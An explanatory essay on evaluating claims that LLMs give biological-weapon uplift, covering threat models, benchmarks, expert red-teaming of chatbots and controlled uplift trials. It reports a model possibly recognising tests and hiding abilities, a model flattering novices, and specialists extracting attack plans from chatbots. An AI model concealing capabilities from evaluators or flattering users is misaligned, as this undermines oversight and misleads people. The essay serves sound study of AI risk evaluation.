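# How to Evaluate Claims of Catastrophic Capability When Uplift Has Not Been Shown

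## What an unproven claim of catastrophic capability is

A claim of catastrophic capability is a statement that a weapon, a technology or an AI system could kill people on a large scale. It is unproven if nobody has shown that the thing works, or that it lets an attacker do something he could not do before. Officials have heard such claims about weapons for generations, and now hear them about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A good deal of research has examined the claim that an LLM could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon.

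The recent history of that claim looks contradictory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could no longer rule out such help. In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large laboratory trial of the question. The trial found no significant effect on its main measure: 5.2% of the novices with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

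The companies' conclusions and the trial's result do not conflict, because they answer different questions. The companies could not exclude meaningful help to a novice, though OpenAI concedes in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it has no "definitive evidence" of such help. Hong and colleagues tested whether LLMs raised the completion rate by an amount that a trial of 153 people could detect, and found no such increase. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the result is consistent with anything from a large fall in the success rate to a rise of about two and a half times. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives much the same reading, that a large effect is unlikely and that measuring its size precisely would take a bigger sample. OpenAI also made its decision in July 2025, when the novices were still in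 the laboratory.

"We cannot rule it out" is still a weak statement on its own. People can say it of nearly any new technology, so it deserves weight only when the speaker has looked hard and can say what they looked for.

### Uplift, baseline, threat model and threshold

*Uplift* is the increase in what a person or group can do with a system, compared with the best alternative they already had. The *baseline* is what the same people achieve without the system, usually with the internet alone. Suppose a hundred people who have never made croissants try to make them using recipe sites and videos, and 20 succeed in making croissants a café could sell. Another hundred similar people also have an AI assistant, and 30 succeed. The baseline is 20%, and the uplift is ten percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase in the success rate.

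Measured uplift depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the comparison group had no recipes, and one in a hundred succeeded, the same assistant would show a thirtyfold uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that reports of red-teaming (exercises in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model) rarely include any baseline, so a reader cannot tell how much the model added to an ordinary web search. They recommend the ratio of aided to unaided success as the main measure of uplift, but this ratio goes to infinity when nobody succeeds unaided. They treat that case as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small study it may equally be luck, since ten people who each have a 5% chance of success will produce no successes about 60% of the time.

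A *threat model* states who would cause the harm, by what steps, with what resources and to what effect. A café owner's threat model might be that a beginner with a home oven and a weekend's practice learns to make croissants, sells them at the market and takes a fifth of the café's Saturday customers. The figure of 1.5 would not apply if the threat were a trained pastry cook, because nobody measured it on pastry cooks. Likewise, the biology trial tested novices, but most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist with a doctorate.

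A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are due. The café owner might decide in January that he will cut his prices once half of all beginners can bake a saleable croissant with the assistant. Writing this down early keeps him from changing the threshold after he sees the result. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Under one of Anthropic's rules, stronger protections are also due when the company has *not yet determined* that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Missing evidence is then a reason for safeguards, so a developer can trigger them without claiming that the danger is real.

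### Four claims that people run together

"This AI is dangerous" can mean that the system contains dangerous information, that it can perform a dangerous task, that it makes a given person more able to cause harm, or that it makes a catastrophe more likely. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and evidence for one may do little to support the next.

A model's knowledge does not always lead to good performance. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But in the trial that Hong and colleagues ran the same year, models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences.

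A model that performs well does not necessarily give its users uplift either. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the same troubleshooting test on their own, while novices working with LLMs scored 28%. Some of that gap may be because the novices had older models. But Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, gave the newspaper a more basic explanation, which is that a user who needs the model's help will not know when its advice is bad.

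Greater ability does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely, because a person must also want to cause one and complete every remaining step. According to Transformer, the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Olvera writes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the laboratory work in the trial was only a fraction of what a weapon requires.

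Conversely, a trial in which novices gain little does not show that the models lack dangerous knowledge. It also does not show that the risk is unchanged, since a model might help an expert, or help with the planning and logistics that a laboratory trial leaves out.

In many public disputes, the two sides are discussing different claims. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), experts who test chatbots for AI companies describe answers that alarmed them. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman's evidence is about what the system knows and can produce, while the companies' reply is about uplift and catastrophe, so they could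 both be right. (His evidence does weaken the reply somewhat, because a novice with a search engine cannot look up what he has not thought to ask.) Headlines also substitute one claim for another. OpenAI said that it lacked definitive evidence. Semafor reported this under the title *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), which presents the increase as fact, although the article itself says "might raise".

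### Why such claims are hard to test

Catastrophes are rare, which makes them hard to study statistically. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that history holds fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, compared with a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. With so few cases, it is hard to say whether lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, three years without one would still be 97% likely.

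Some of the existing evidence is secret. Governments classify much of what they know about weapons programmes, and Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes withhold their results altogether because the details are sensitive. Developers lack information too. Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that restrictions on information left it with "a limited understanding of the threat actors" and of how to connect a model's abilities to real-world risk.

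The most direct test would be to build the weapon, which nobody may do. Even making components to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper cites a Microsoft team that designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences on a computer but did not make any to test whether they were viable, after a warning that others might interpret the work as the pursuit of bioweapons. Researchers therefore rightly use harmless stand-in tasks, but this assumes that skill at the harmless task predicts skill at the harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that such predictions do not always hold.

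A sound study can also describe systems that an attacker no longer has any reason to use, because better models may be released before it is published. In the six months that Active Site took to publish its trial, four new frontier models appeared with improved biological capabilities.

These obstacles make a claim of catastrophic capability as hard to refute as to confirm. As a result, false claims and false reassurances can both persist for years.

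### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evidence dilemma* for the problem policymakers face when they have to decide about a new technology before there is strong evidence of its benefits or risks. If they act early, they may introduce useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In this dilemma, Vaccaro and colleagues believe that a study that misses a dangerous model does more damage than one that raises a false alarm. That seems right if the danger is mass death and the precaution is a filter on a chatbot. It is less clear when the precaution is broad. Some of the scientists in SFist's account warn that tighter limits on AI in biology could hold back medical research, and people can die for lack of a drug that nobody discovered.

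Whether a developer can undo the decision also matters. Anthropic kept the option of removing its added protections if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work, which anyone can download and run) cannot take them back. So the case for acting on limited evidence is strongest when the precaution imposes little burden and is reversible, and the alternative is permanent.

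The argument that we can't wait for proof can be abused, though, because people can make it for a baseless claim as easily as for a well-supported one. Anyone who makes it still needs to say what evidence there is.

### Who makes the claims, and what they stand to gain

A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. But if the speaker would have made the same claim whether or not it was true, the assertion is not evidence either way, and only the evidence behind it counts.

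Developers have motives both to find their models safe and to warn that they are dangerous. A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, as Bengio and colleagues observe. This gives the firm a reason to find its model safe. But a warning also signals to customers and investors that the product is powerful, and it may encourage rules that smaller firms struggle to meet. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI could put mass killing within reach of malicious but otherwise average people, the warning is both a liability for his company and an advertisement for it. Firms can also win praise for caution. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classing its model as high-capability without definitive evidence. The praise may well be deserved, but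 it is still a benefit to a firm that adopts a precautionary label.

Researchers gain attention, grants and contracts when a danger looks serious, and some who raise the alarm consult for the AI companies. The sums are now large. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sceptics have incentives too, since a reputation for debunking hype can help their careers. But incentives do not determine what people publish. Active Site works on this risk, and it published a result that gave its field less cause for alarm.

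Intelligence services, rivals and attackers seldom explain their motives, so an evaluator has to infer them from each party's position. An intelligence service will probably suffer more for failing to warn of an attack than for warning of one that never comes, so it has an incentive to warn. It may also know things that nobody else does, but the secrecy it needs to protect its sources also hides its mistakes, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a warning rests on secret knowledge or on an error.

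A rival can gain from a claim about someone else's capability. A government that describes an adversary's weapon as formidable has an argument for funding its own. A company benefits if regulators restrict a competitor's model, and a company that releases its model weights publicly benefits if regulators decide the risk is overblown.

An attacker can spread fear or deter an enemy by claiming to have a weapon that doesn't exist. One who has a working weapon and means to use it has good reason to keep quiet, so silence offers little reassurance.

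## Stating the claim so that evidence can count for or against it

"This could kill millions" is hard to disprove, because neither a trial that finds no uplift nor ten years without an attack would contradict it. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, object that American policy on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is increasingly based on scenarios of this kind, and that officials adopt them without stress-testing their assumptions. They are most suspicious of assumptions that no real incident supports. That suspicion is reasonable, but we can't reject every such assumption, because a new kind of attack has no record until it happens. It is still fair to ask people who give a warning to say exactly what they are claiming and what would change their minds.

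### Turning the warning into a testable statement

A testable claim specifies the actor, their skill and resources, the steps they must complete, the baseline, the size of the harm, and the result that would refute the claim. The table does this for a hypothetical claim that a certain chatbot at least doubles an attacker's chance of success.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Two people who want to cause mass casualties |
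| Skill and resources | Biology degrees, no weapons experience, $50,000 and one year |
| Steps | Everything from the first plan to the attack itself |
| Baseline | The same two people with the internet, textbooks and colleagues |
| Size of harm | At least 1,000 deaths |
| Refuting result | On harmless stand-in tasks the success rate does not double, and the margin of error excludes a doubling |

No trial can test the whole claim. Stand-in tasks cover only some of the steps, and the number of deaths has to be estimated by judgement, so whoever makes the claim should say which parts were measured.

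Developers often say little about the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies. Magic was unusually specific about cyber attacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind wrote of "low to medium resourced actors", which could cover a very wide range of people, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. If two evaluators both say "novice" but mean different kinds of people, they are measuring uplift from different starting points, so their results can't be compared.

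Zhang proposes that evaluators grade the attacker on six attributes before testing: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. One example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has several months and the use of a university laboratory, and can spend less than $1,000. Because this person already knows what a knowledge quiz would test, Zhang suggests recruiting people with doctoral training and giving them long planning tasks. We would learn little about this attacker from studying second-year undergraduates. The six attributes do not cover whether such a person would want to attack.

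The list of steps has to run all the way to the harm. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that most assessments stop at the design of a biological agent, which is not yet a weapon. For any new technology, she would ask which stage it speeds up, whether the effect carries over into later stages, and what new complications and expertise it brings.

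The baseline should match the actor too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses internet access as the baseline, which suits a novice working alone. The graduate researcher can also ask colleagues and a supervisor, and a study that excluded them would exaggerate what the model adds.

A claim should give a number for the size of the harm. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) point out that "biological weapon" covers everything from poison sent through the post to an engineered pathogen that could kill millions. Non-state groups have so far managed only basic attacks. Evidence that a chatbot helps with a crude attack therefore does little to support a claim about millions of deaths.

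People most often leave out the result that would refute the claim. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He is right about "safe", which covers every attacker and every method, but a test can count against a narrower claim, such as the one in the table.

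Anthropic comes close to naming a result that would refute its claim. It says it would be less worried if the practical difficulties of laboratory work were great enough to thwart "any novice in a lab". Almost no study could meet this condition if it is taken literally. The trial by Hong and colleagues didn't, because a few novices finished the core tasks. It would be better to state in advance how low the novices' success rate would have to be.

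### Multiplying the steps

Olvera multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an attack to argue that an unskilled attacker will almost certainly fail even with an LLM. Suppose an attack has seven steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 50% chance. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If an LLM raises the chance for two of the steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 2.5%, which is about three times as high but still small.

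The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the attacker gets only one try at each step. If he gets two, he fails a step only when both tries fail, so a 50% chance of success at each step rises to 75%, and the whole chain succeeds about 13% of the time. With the LLM's help on the same two steps, it succeeds about 23% of the time. Allowing a second try thus lowers the risk ratio from about 3.2 to about 1.7 but raises the absolute gain from under two percentage points to about ten, so an evaluator who reported only the ratio would make the more dangerous situation look milder.

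To try again, an attacker has to notice that a step has failed and have the money and time to repeat it without attracting attention. The assumption that an attacker gets only one try may be nearly right for someone in a hurry, but it may greatly underestimate the chance of success for a patient group with its own premises.

The calculation also treats the seven steps as independent, but in practice a skilled team does well at all of them. Suppose that one team in ten has a 95% chance at every step and the other nine have 45%. The average at each step is still 50%, but about 7% of all teams now complete the chain, roughly nine times as many as under independence. Nearly all of the successes come from the skilled tenth, and an average over all attackers hides this.

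Olvera chose 50% per step as an illustration, and nobody has measured it. At 80% per step, the same chain succeeds 21% of the time. The number of steps is also partly the writer's choice. Someone who splits each step in two and leaves every piece at 50% will get 0.006% for the same attack. People can therefore reach nearly any answer, and a long list of plausible-looking steps tends to produce a reassuringly low one.

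If one step of an attack has a 1% chance of success and cannot be repeated, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however much help the attacker gets with the other steps. So finding the hardest step and asking whether the model helps with it is more useful than counting how many steps it helps with.

### How much of the skill can be put into words

Many specialists think the hardest steps are those that depend on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and concludes that lack of expertise is the greatest barrier. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traces the opposite view to a bad analogy with nuclear weapons. Analysts used to asking whether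 a country can get the material and technology see that biological equipment is sold openly, and conclude that the weapons must be easy to make.

Her best evidence is a Soviet case. One institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to the plant in Kazakhstan that was to produce it. The plant's staff were trained and had state support, but they could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took another three years, for a total of five, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

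SecureBio is a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* agrees that science often relies on tacit knowledge that is hard to find. But when OpenAI's o3 model beat most virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, began to doubt that this knowledge was impossible to put into words. He suggested to Transformer that people may call it tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas an LLM can. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise says that one way LLMs could help inexperienced attackers is by substituting for knowledge that was once tacit.

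Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" covers. The sociologist Harry Collins, on whose work Zhang draws, separates three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, such as a baker's knowledge that his dough needs longer on cold mornings. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as his feel for the dough. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, such as a kitchen staff who know how to get through a Saturday rush although no one of them could explain how. Revill and Jefferson, who apply these ideas to biological weapons, argue that information technology has already eroded *some* tacit knowledge. The weak kind is the obvious candidate, since someone has probably posted details like the baker's online.

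Götting's argument is strong for this weak kind of tacit knowledge. SecureBio's test consists of written questions with written answers, so a high score shows that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words. It can't show whether a beginner could physically do what the answers describe. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from working beside a mentor and includes muscle memory, which no written test examines. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* goes too far when it warns, based on this test, that AI risks "turning amateurs into capable threat actors", because the test compared models with experts and included no amateurs.

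The Soviet case doesn't settle the matter either. Some of what the visiting scientists supplied may have been knowledge they could have written down if anyone had known to ask, and an LLM might now supply that. It is harder to see how an LLM could have replaced the three years of adaptation, because nobody knew how to run the process at that plant until someone had done the experiments there, so a model could not have learned it. But the plant was producing for an army. A small group that needed far less might avoid some of the plant's problems, though it would also have far fewer people to solve the rest.

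Direct laboratory evidence is thin. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight participants and basic tasks, comparing people who had an LLM with people who had only the internet. It showed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial with harder tasks. Its low completion rates seem to fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account better, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models, although people can fail to finish for reasons other than a lack of hands-on skill.

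### Novices, experts and the people between them

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest when applied to beginners, who cannot tell good advice from bad. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, though they would still have to check its answers in the lab. A study's findings can therefore depend on whom it tests, and researchers disagree about whom to study.

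The case for studying novices is mainly that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a thousand is an expert, and that experts are no more and no less likely than anyone else to want to commit mass murder. Then each expert would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice before the experts posed as great a danger. Novices are also easier to study, because a researcher can recruit a hundred people with no experience and treat them as roughly interchangeable. A virologist with three years at the bench and one with twenty are not interchangeable at all. (A trial can get round some of this by having each expert do one task with the model and a matched task without it.)

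A 1,000-fold increase in the chance of completing a chain of steps can still leave that chance very small. Suppose a task has seven steps, and a novice has a 10% chance of success at each. A trained biologist has a 90% chance at five of them and a 10% chance at the two outside her field. If an LLM raises the chance at those two steps to 50% for both people, each person's chance of completing the task rises 25-fold. The novice's chance goes from one in ten million to one in 400,000, which hardly matters, while the biologist's goes from 0.6% to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but in general, help matters most to people who can already do most of the steps.

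Trained people may also get better help. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic had specialists try to get dangerous help from two recent models, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. If that holds, uplift should appear first among trained people, and a policy that waits for novices to succeed will detect it late.

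"Expert" is also ambiguous. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in a typology that Zhang adopts, reserves the term for people who combine advanced theory with practical experience of weapons work. A person with advanced training in a relevant science but no such experience is a *sub-expert*. Most of the "experts" in the public argument are sub-experts, including the disgruntled virologist who worries many specialists, and so is the biologist with two weak steps.

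Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its evaluations focused on non-experts, and many developers define their thresholds in terms of non-experts too. Amazon's, for example, refers to a "non-subject matter expert". Testing those thresholds requires studies of novices. But we can infer very little about sub-experts from a null result in novices, and if only one new study could be run, sub-experts seem the better subject. Concern has already begun to extend to more capable actors. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

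### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1990s that wanted to kill large numbers of people and had money and members with scientific training. Its attempts at a biological attack in 1993 killed nobody. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Transformer reports that the attack could have killed hundreds, possibly thousands, if the cult had carried it out as originally planned.

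People who doubt that AI changes much can point out that intent, money and degrees were not enough for Aum. Secrecy probably made the group's work harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley includes Aum among the programmes whose history suggests that the mere prospect of an inspection or a police visit can make a group halt work, move its equipment or destroy what it has made. With each interruption, a group loses some of the practice it might have learned from.

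The chemical programme also shows that a group can complete many difficult steps in a chain and still do badly at the end. The cult produced a weapon, but David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult's members had not worked out where and how to carry out the release. That was partly a failure of planning, and LLMs may be good at planning. Götting says researchers understand this operational side less well, since most evaluations test whether a model can help design and produce a pathogen. An evaluator who took Aum as the threat model would therefore study a well-funded group of trained people and pay as much attention to planning and coordination as to laboratory work.

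Aum is a single case, though, and an unusual one. The cult's chemical programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, by Zhang's figures, while nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, cost about $900,000. A group with Aum's money and aims has cheaper ways to kill, and anyone who claims that AI will lead such groups to biological weapons should explain why the groups would choose the difficult way.

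## What benchmarks, expert testing and planning trials show

Most of the evidence about LLMs and biological weapons comes from work done on a computer rather than in a laboratory, largely because it is cheap. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, developing a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring a model, costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it again on each new release costs much less. A laboratory trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. An official who must assess a new model in the week it comes out will therefore have benchmark scores, probably some reports from specialists who questioned the model, and possibly results from a trial in which people wrote plans with its help.

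### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting and on which o3 beat most virologists, is one of the biology benchmarks that AI developers report most often. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) rate it well above its main competitors as a guide to real danger. One competitor resembles a science quiz. In another, models must spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct version. SecureBio's writers tried to choose problems whose answers can't be found online, and many questions include images.

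Each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand. So a score of 50% is much better here than on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

The scores below come from Ho and Berg, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks), and from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). This Zhang is not the one who wrote the threat-actor taxonomy.

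| Who answered | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet alone | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Expert virologists with the internet, in their own specialties | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| Novices with LLMs | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 43.8% | Ho and Berg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% | Anthropic |

The novices' score rose sharply with help, from 5.1% to 27.7%, which put them slightly ahead of the experts. But the unaided novices may have done little better than guess, and the comparison with experts is not quite fair. Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, as a virologist with a failed experiment normally would. The models' lead over the experts is much larger, and the limits on the experts can't easily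 explain it.

A model that can't work out why an experiment failed, even when testers have tried hard to get its best performance, is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through one. A low score on this test therefore counts against threat models in which the LLM stands in for a mentor, but not against those in which it helps choose a target or organise purchases. Testers have to try hard because, as SecureBio warns, scores are usually a lower bound. A motivated user may give the model better tools or instructions than the testers did, and the model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do.

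A high score is less conclusive. In every question, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and written them down. A beginner in a lab has to do all of that before he can ask the model anything useful, and then he has to judge the reply and act on it. Scores can also overstate ability if the answers have leaked into the model's training data, so SecureBio recommends keeping some questions private.

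### What specialists find when they question a model

In expert testing, specialists question a model and judge how dangerous its answers are, usually without a control group. They can follow up on vague answers and ask questions that have no answer key, such as how an attacker would avoid detection.

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of David Relman's experience. An AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot set out a plan for an attack, from altering a known pathogen to releasing it where it would kill the most people. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company then added some safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient. He would not name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement, and he withheld the details for fear of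 inspiring someone.

Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen transcripts, which it showed to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked at one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because they often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could do the laboratory work, but he too worried about experienced people.

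This is good evidence that the answers exist. To show that they *help*, a study would have to compare them with what the same user could find in the same time without a chatbot, and check that they are correct and that the user could act on them. The companies deny that the answers help much. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Nobody has published a comparison showing that the companies are wrong.

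Another problem with relying on experts is that they have knowledge a novice lacks. One scientist received 8,000 words of instructions and judged them not entirely accurate but still useful to someone with bad intentions. Unlike him, the novice whom the test is supposed to represent could not tell which parts were wrong, and might get very little from the same document. We also don't know how many dull or useless conversations these scientists had for each one that alarmed them.

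Evidence that an attacker used a chatbot also doesn't establish how much it helped. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in August 2025 on suspicion of plotting an attack, and a lead investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information already available online. The case doesn't show whether the advice got him any further than a search engine would have.

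Developers can make expert testing more systematic. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists work through an attack scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights a world-leading expert might supply). Anthropic counted all the ratings, not just the alarming ones, and set out which results it would treat as a warning. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists complained that it tended to suggest elaborate schemes over simple ones and seldom challenged bad ideas. Several noticed that it seemed most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, though one of them pointed out that people also find it hardest to spot errors outside their own field.

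If experts who know exactly what to ask for spend hours with a model and can't get a workable plan, a novice probably can't either. If the experts do get one, that is mostly evidence about experts, and without a control group it shows only what they think they gained.

### Planning trials and the first null results

A planning trial provides the missing comparison between people working with and without a model. Both groups write a plan or answer questions, and graders score their written work.

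Early trials found little evidence of uplift. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the LLM made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With the model, accuracy scores on a ten-point scale were 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

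Both organisations published in 2024, and RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, so their results are out of date. Even at the time, a comparison of 15 teams could have missed a fairly large effect, and RAND's teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI's experts seemed to gain more than its students, which would make sense if people need some knowledge to use the advice, but the difference may well be due to chance.

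### Anthropic's acquisition trials

The results changed in 2025. Anthropic gave people without weapons expertise up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 members, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers. It lists no such trial for the other six developers.

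Anthropic reported that the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and the group using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The control group scored about 25%, so the other two averaged roughly 63% and 43%. Anthropic also reported substantially fewer critical failures in the plans written with Claude. It contrasted these results with the null result from 2023 and took the change as a sign that the models had become more worrying.

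The improvement in the written plans is probably real, but 2.53 is a ratio of marks, not a risk ratio, which would compare how often people succeed. For example, a weapons plan that gets 63 marks out of 100 has about two and a half times the marks of one that gets 25, but both could contain a mistake that would stop the weapon from working.

Ho and Berg had trouble working out what the scores meant. Anthropic had said that a fivefold gain would indicate significant additional risk, but five times 25% is 125%, and the company did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. It also kept the grading rubric private. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed rubric for a weapons plan is close to a set of instructions, but that doesn't justify withholding the range of the scale. With ten people or fewer in a group and a rubric that outsiders can't see, readers have to take much of the result on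 trust.

### Novices who scored less than their own chatbots

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each did roughly one long computing task, either with LLMs or without. Participants using LLMs could consult several leading models and compare the answers, as a real attacker could.

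The headline result is that LLMs made the novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones), not the share of answers that are right. After statistical adjustment, that share rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, closer to three and a half times. The effect is large by either measure, and the interval is far from 1.

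The one exception among the eight was a long virology task on which novices with LLMs scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the benefit the models could provide. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the relevant information, and an attacker who already had the right papers would gain less. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the task is not a clean test.

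LLMs often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, LLMs alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. On a general test of biology research skills, the figures were 61% and 42%. Novices clearly beat the best model on only one benchmark, and that result is weak evidence because some participants had found the questions online.

A benchmark score for a model alone will therefore often overstate what a beginner achieves with it. But beginners may do better as they learn to use these systems, even if the models don't improve. In this trial, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the shortfall probably came from participants overruling correct answers.

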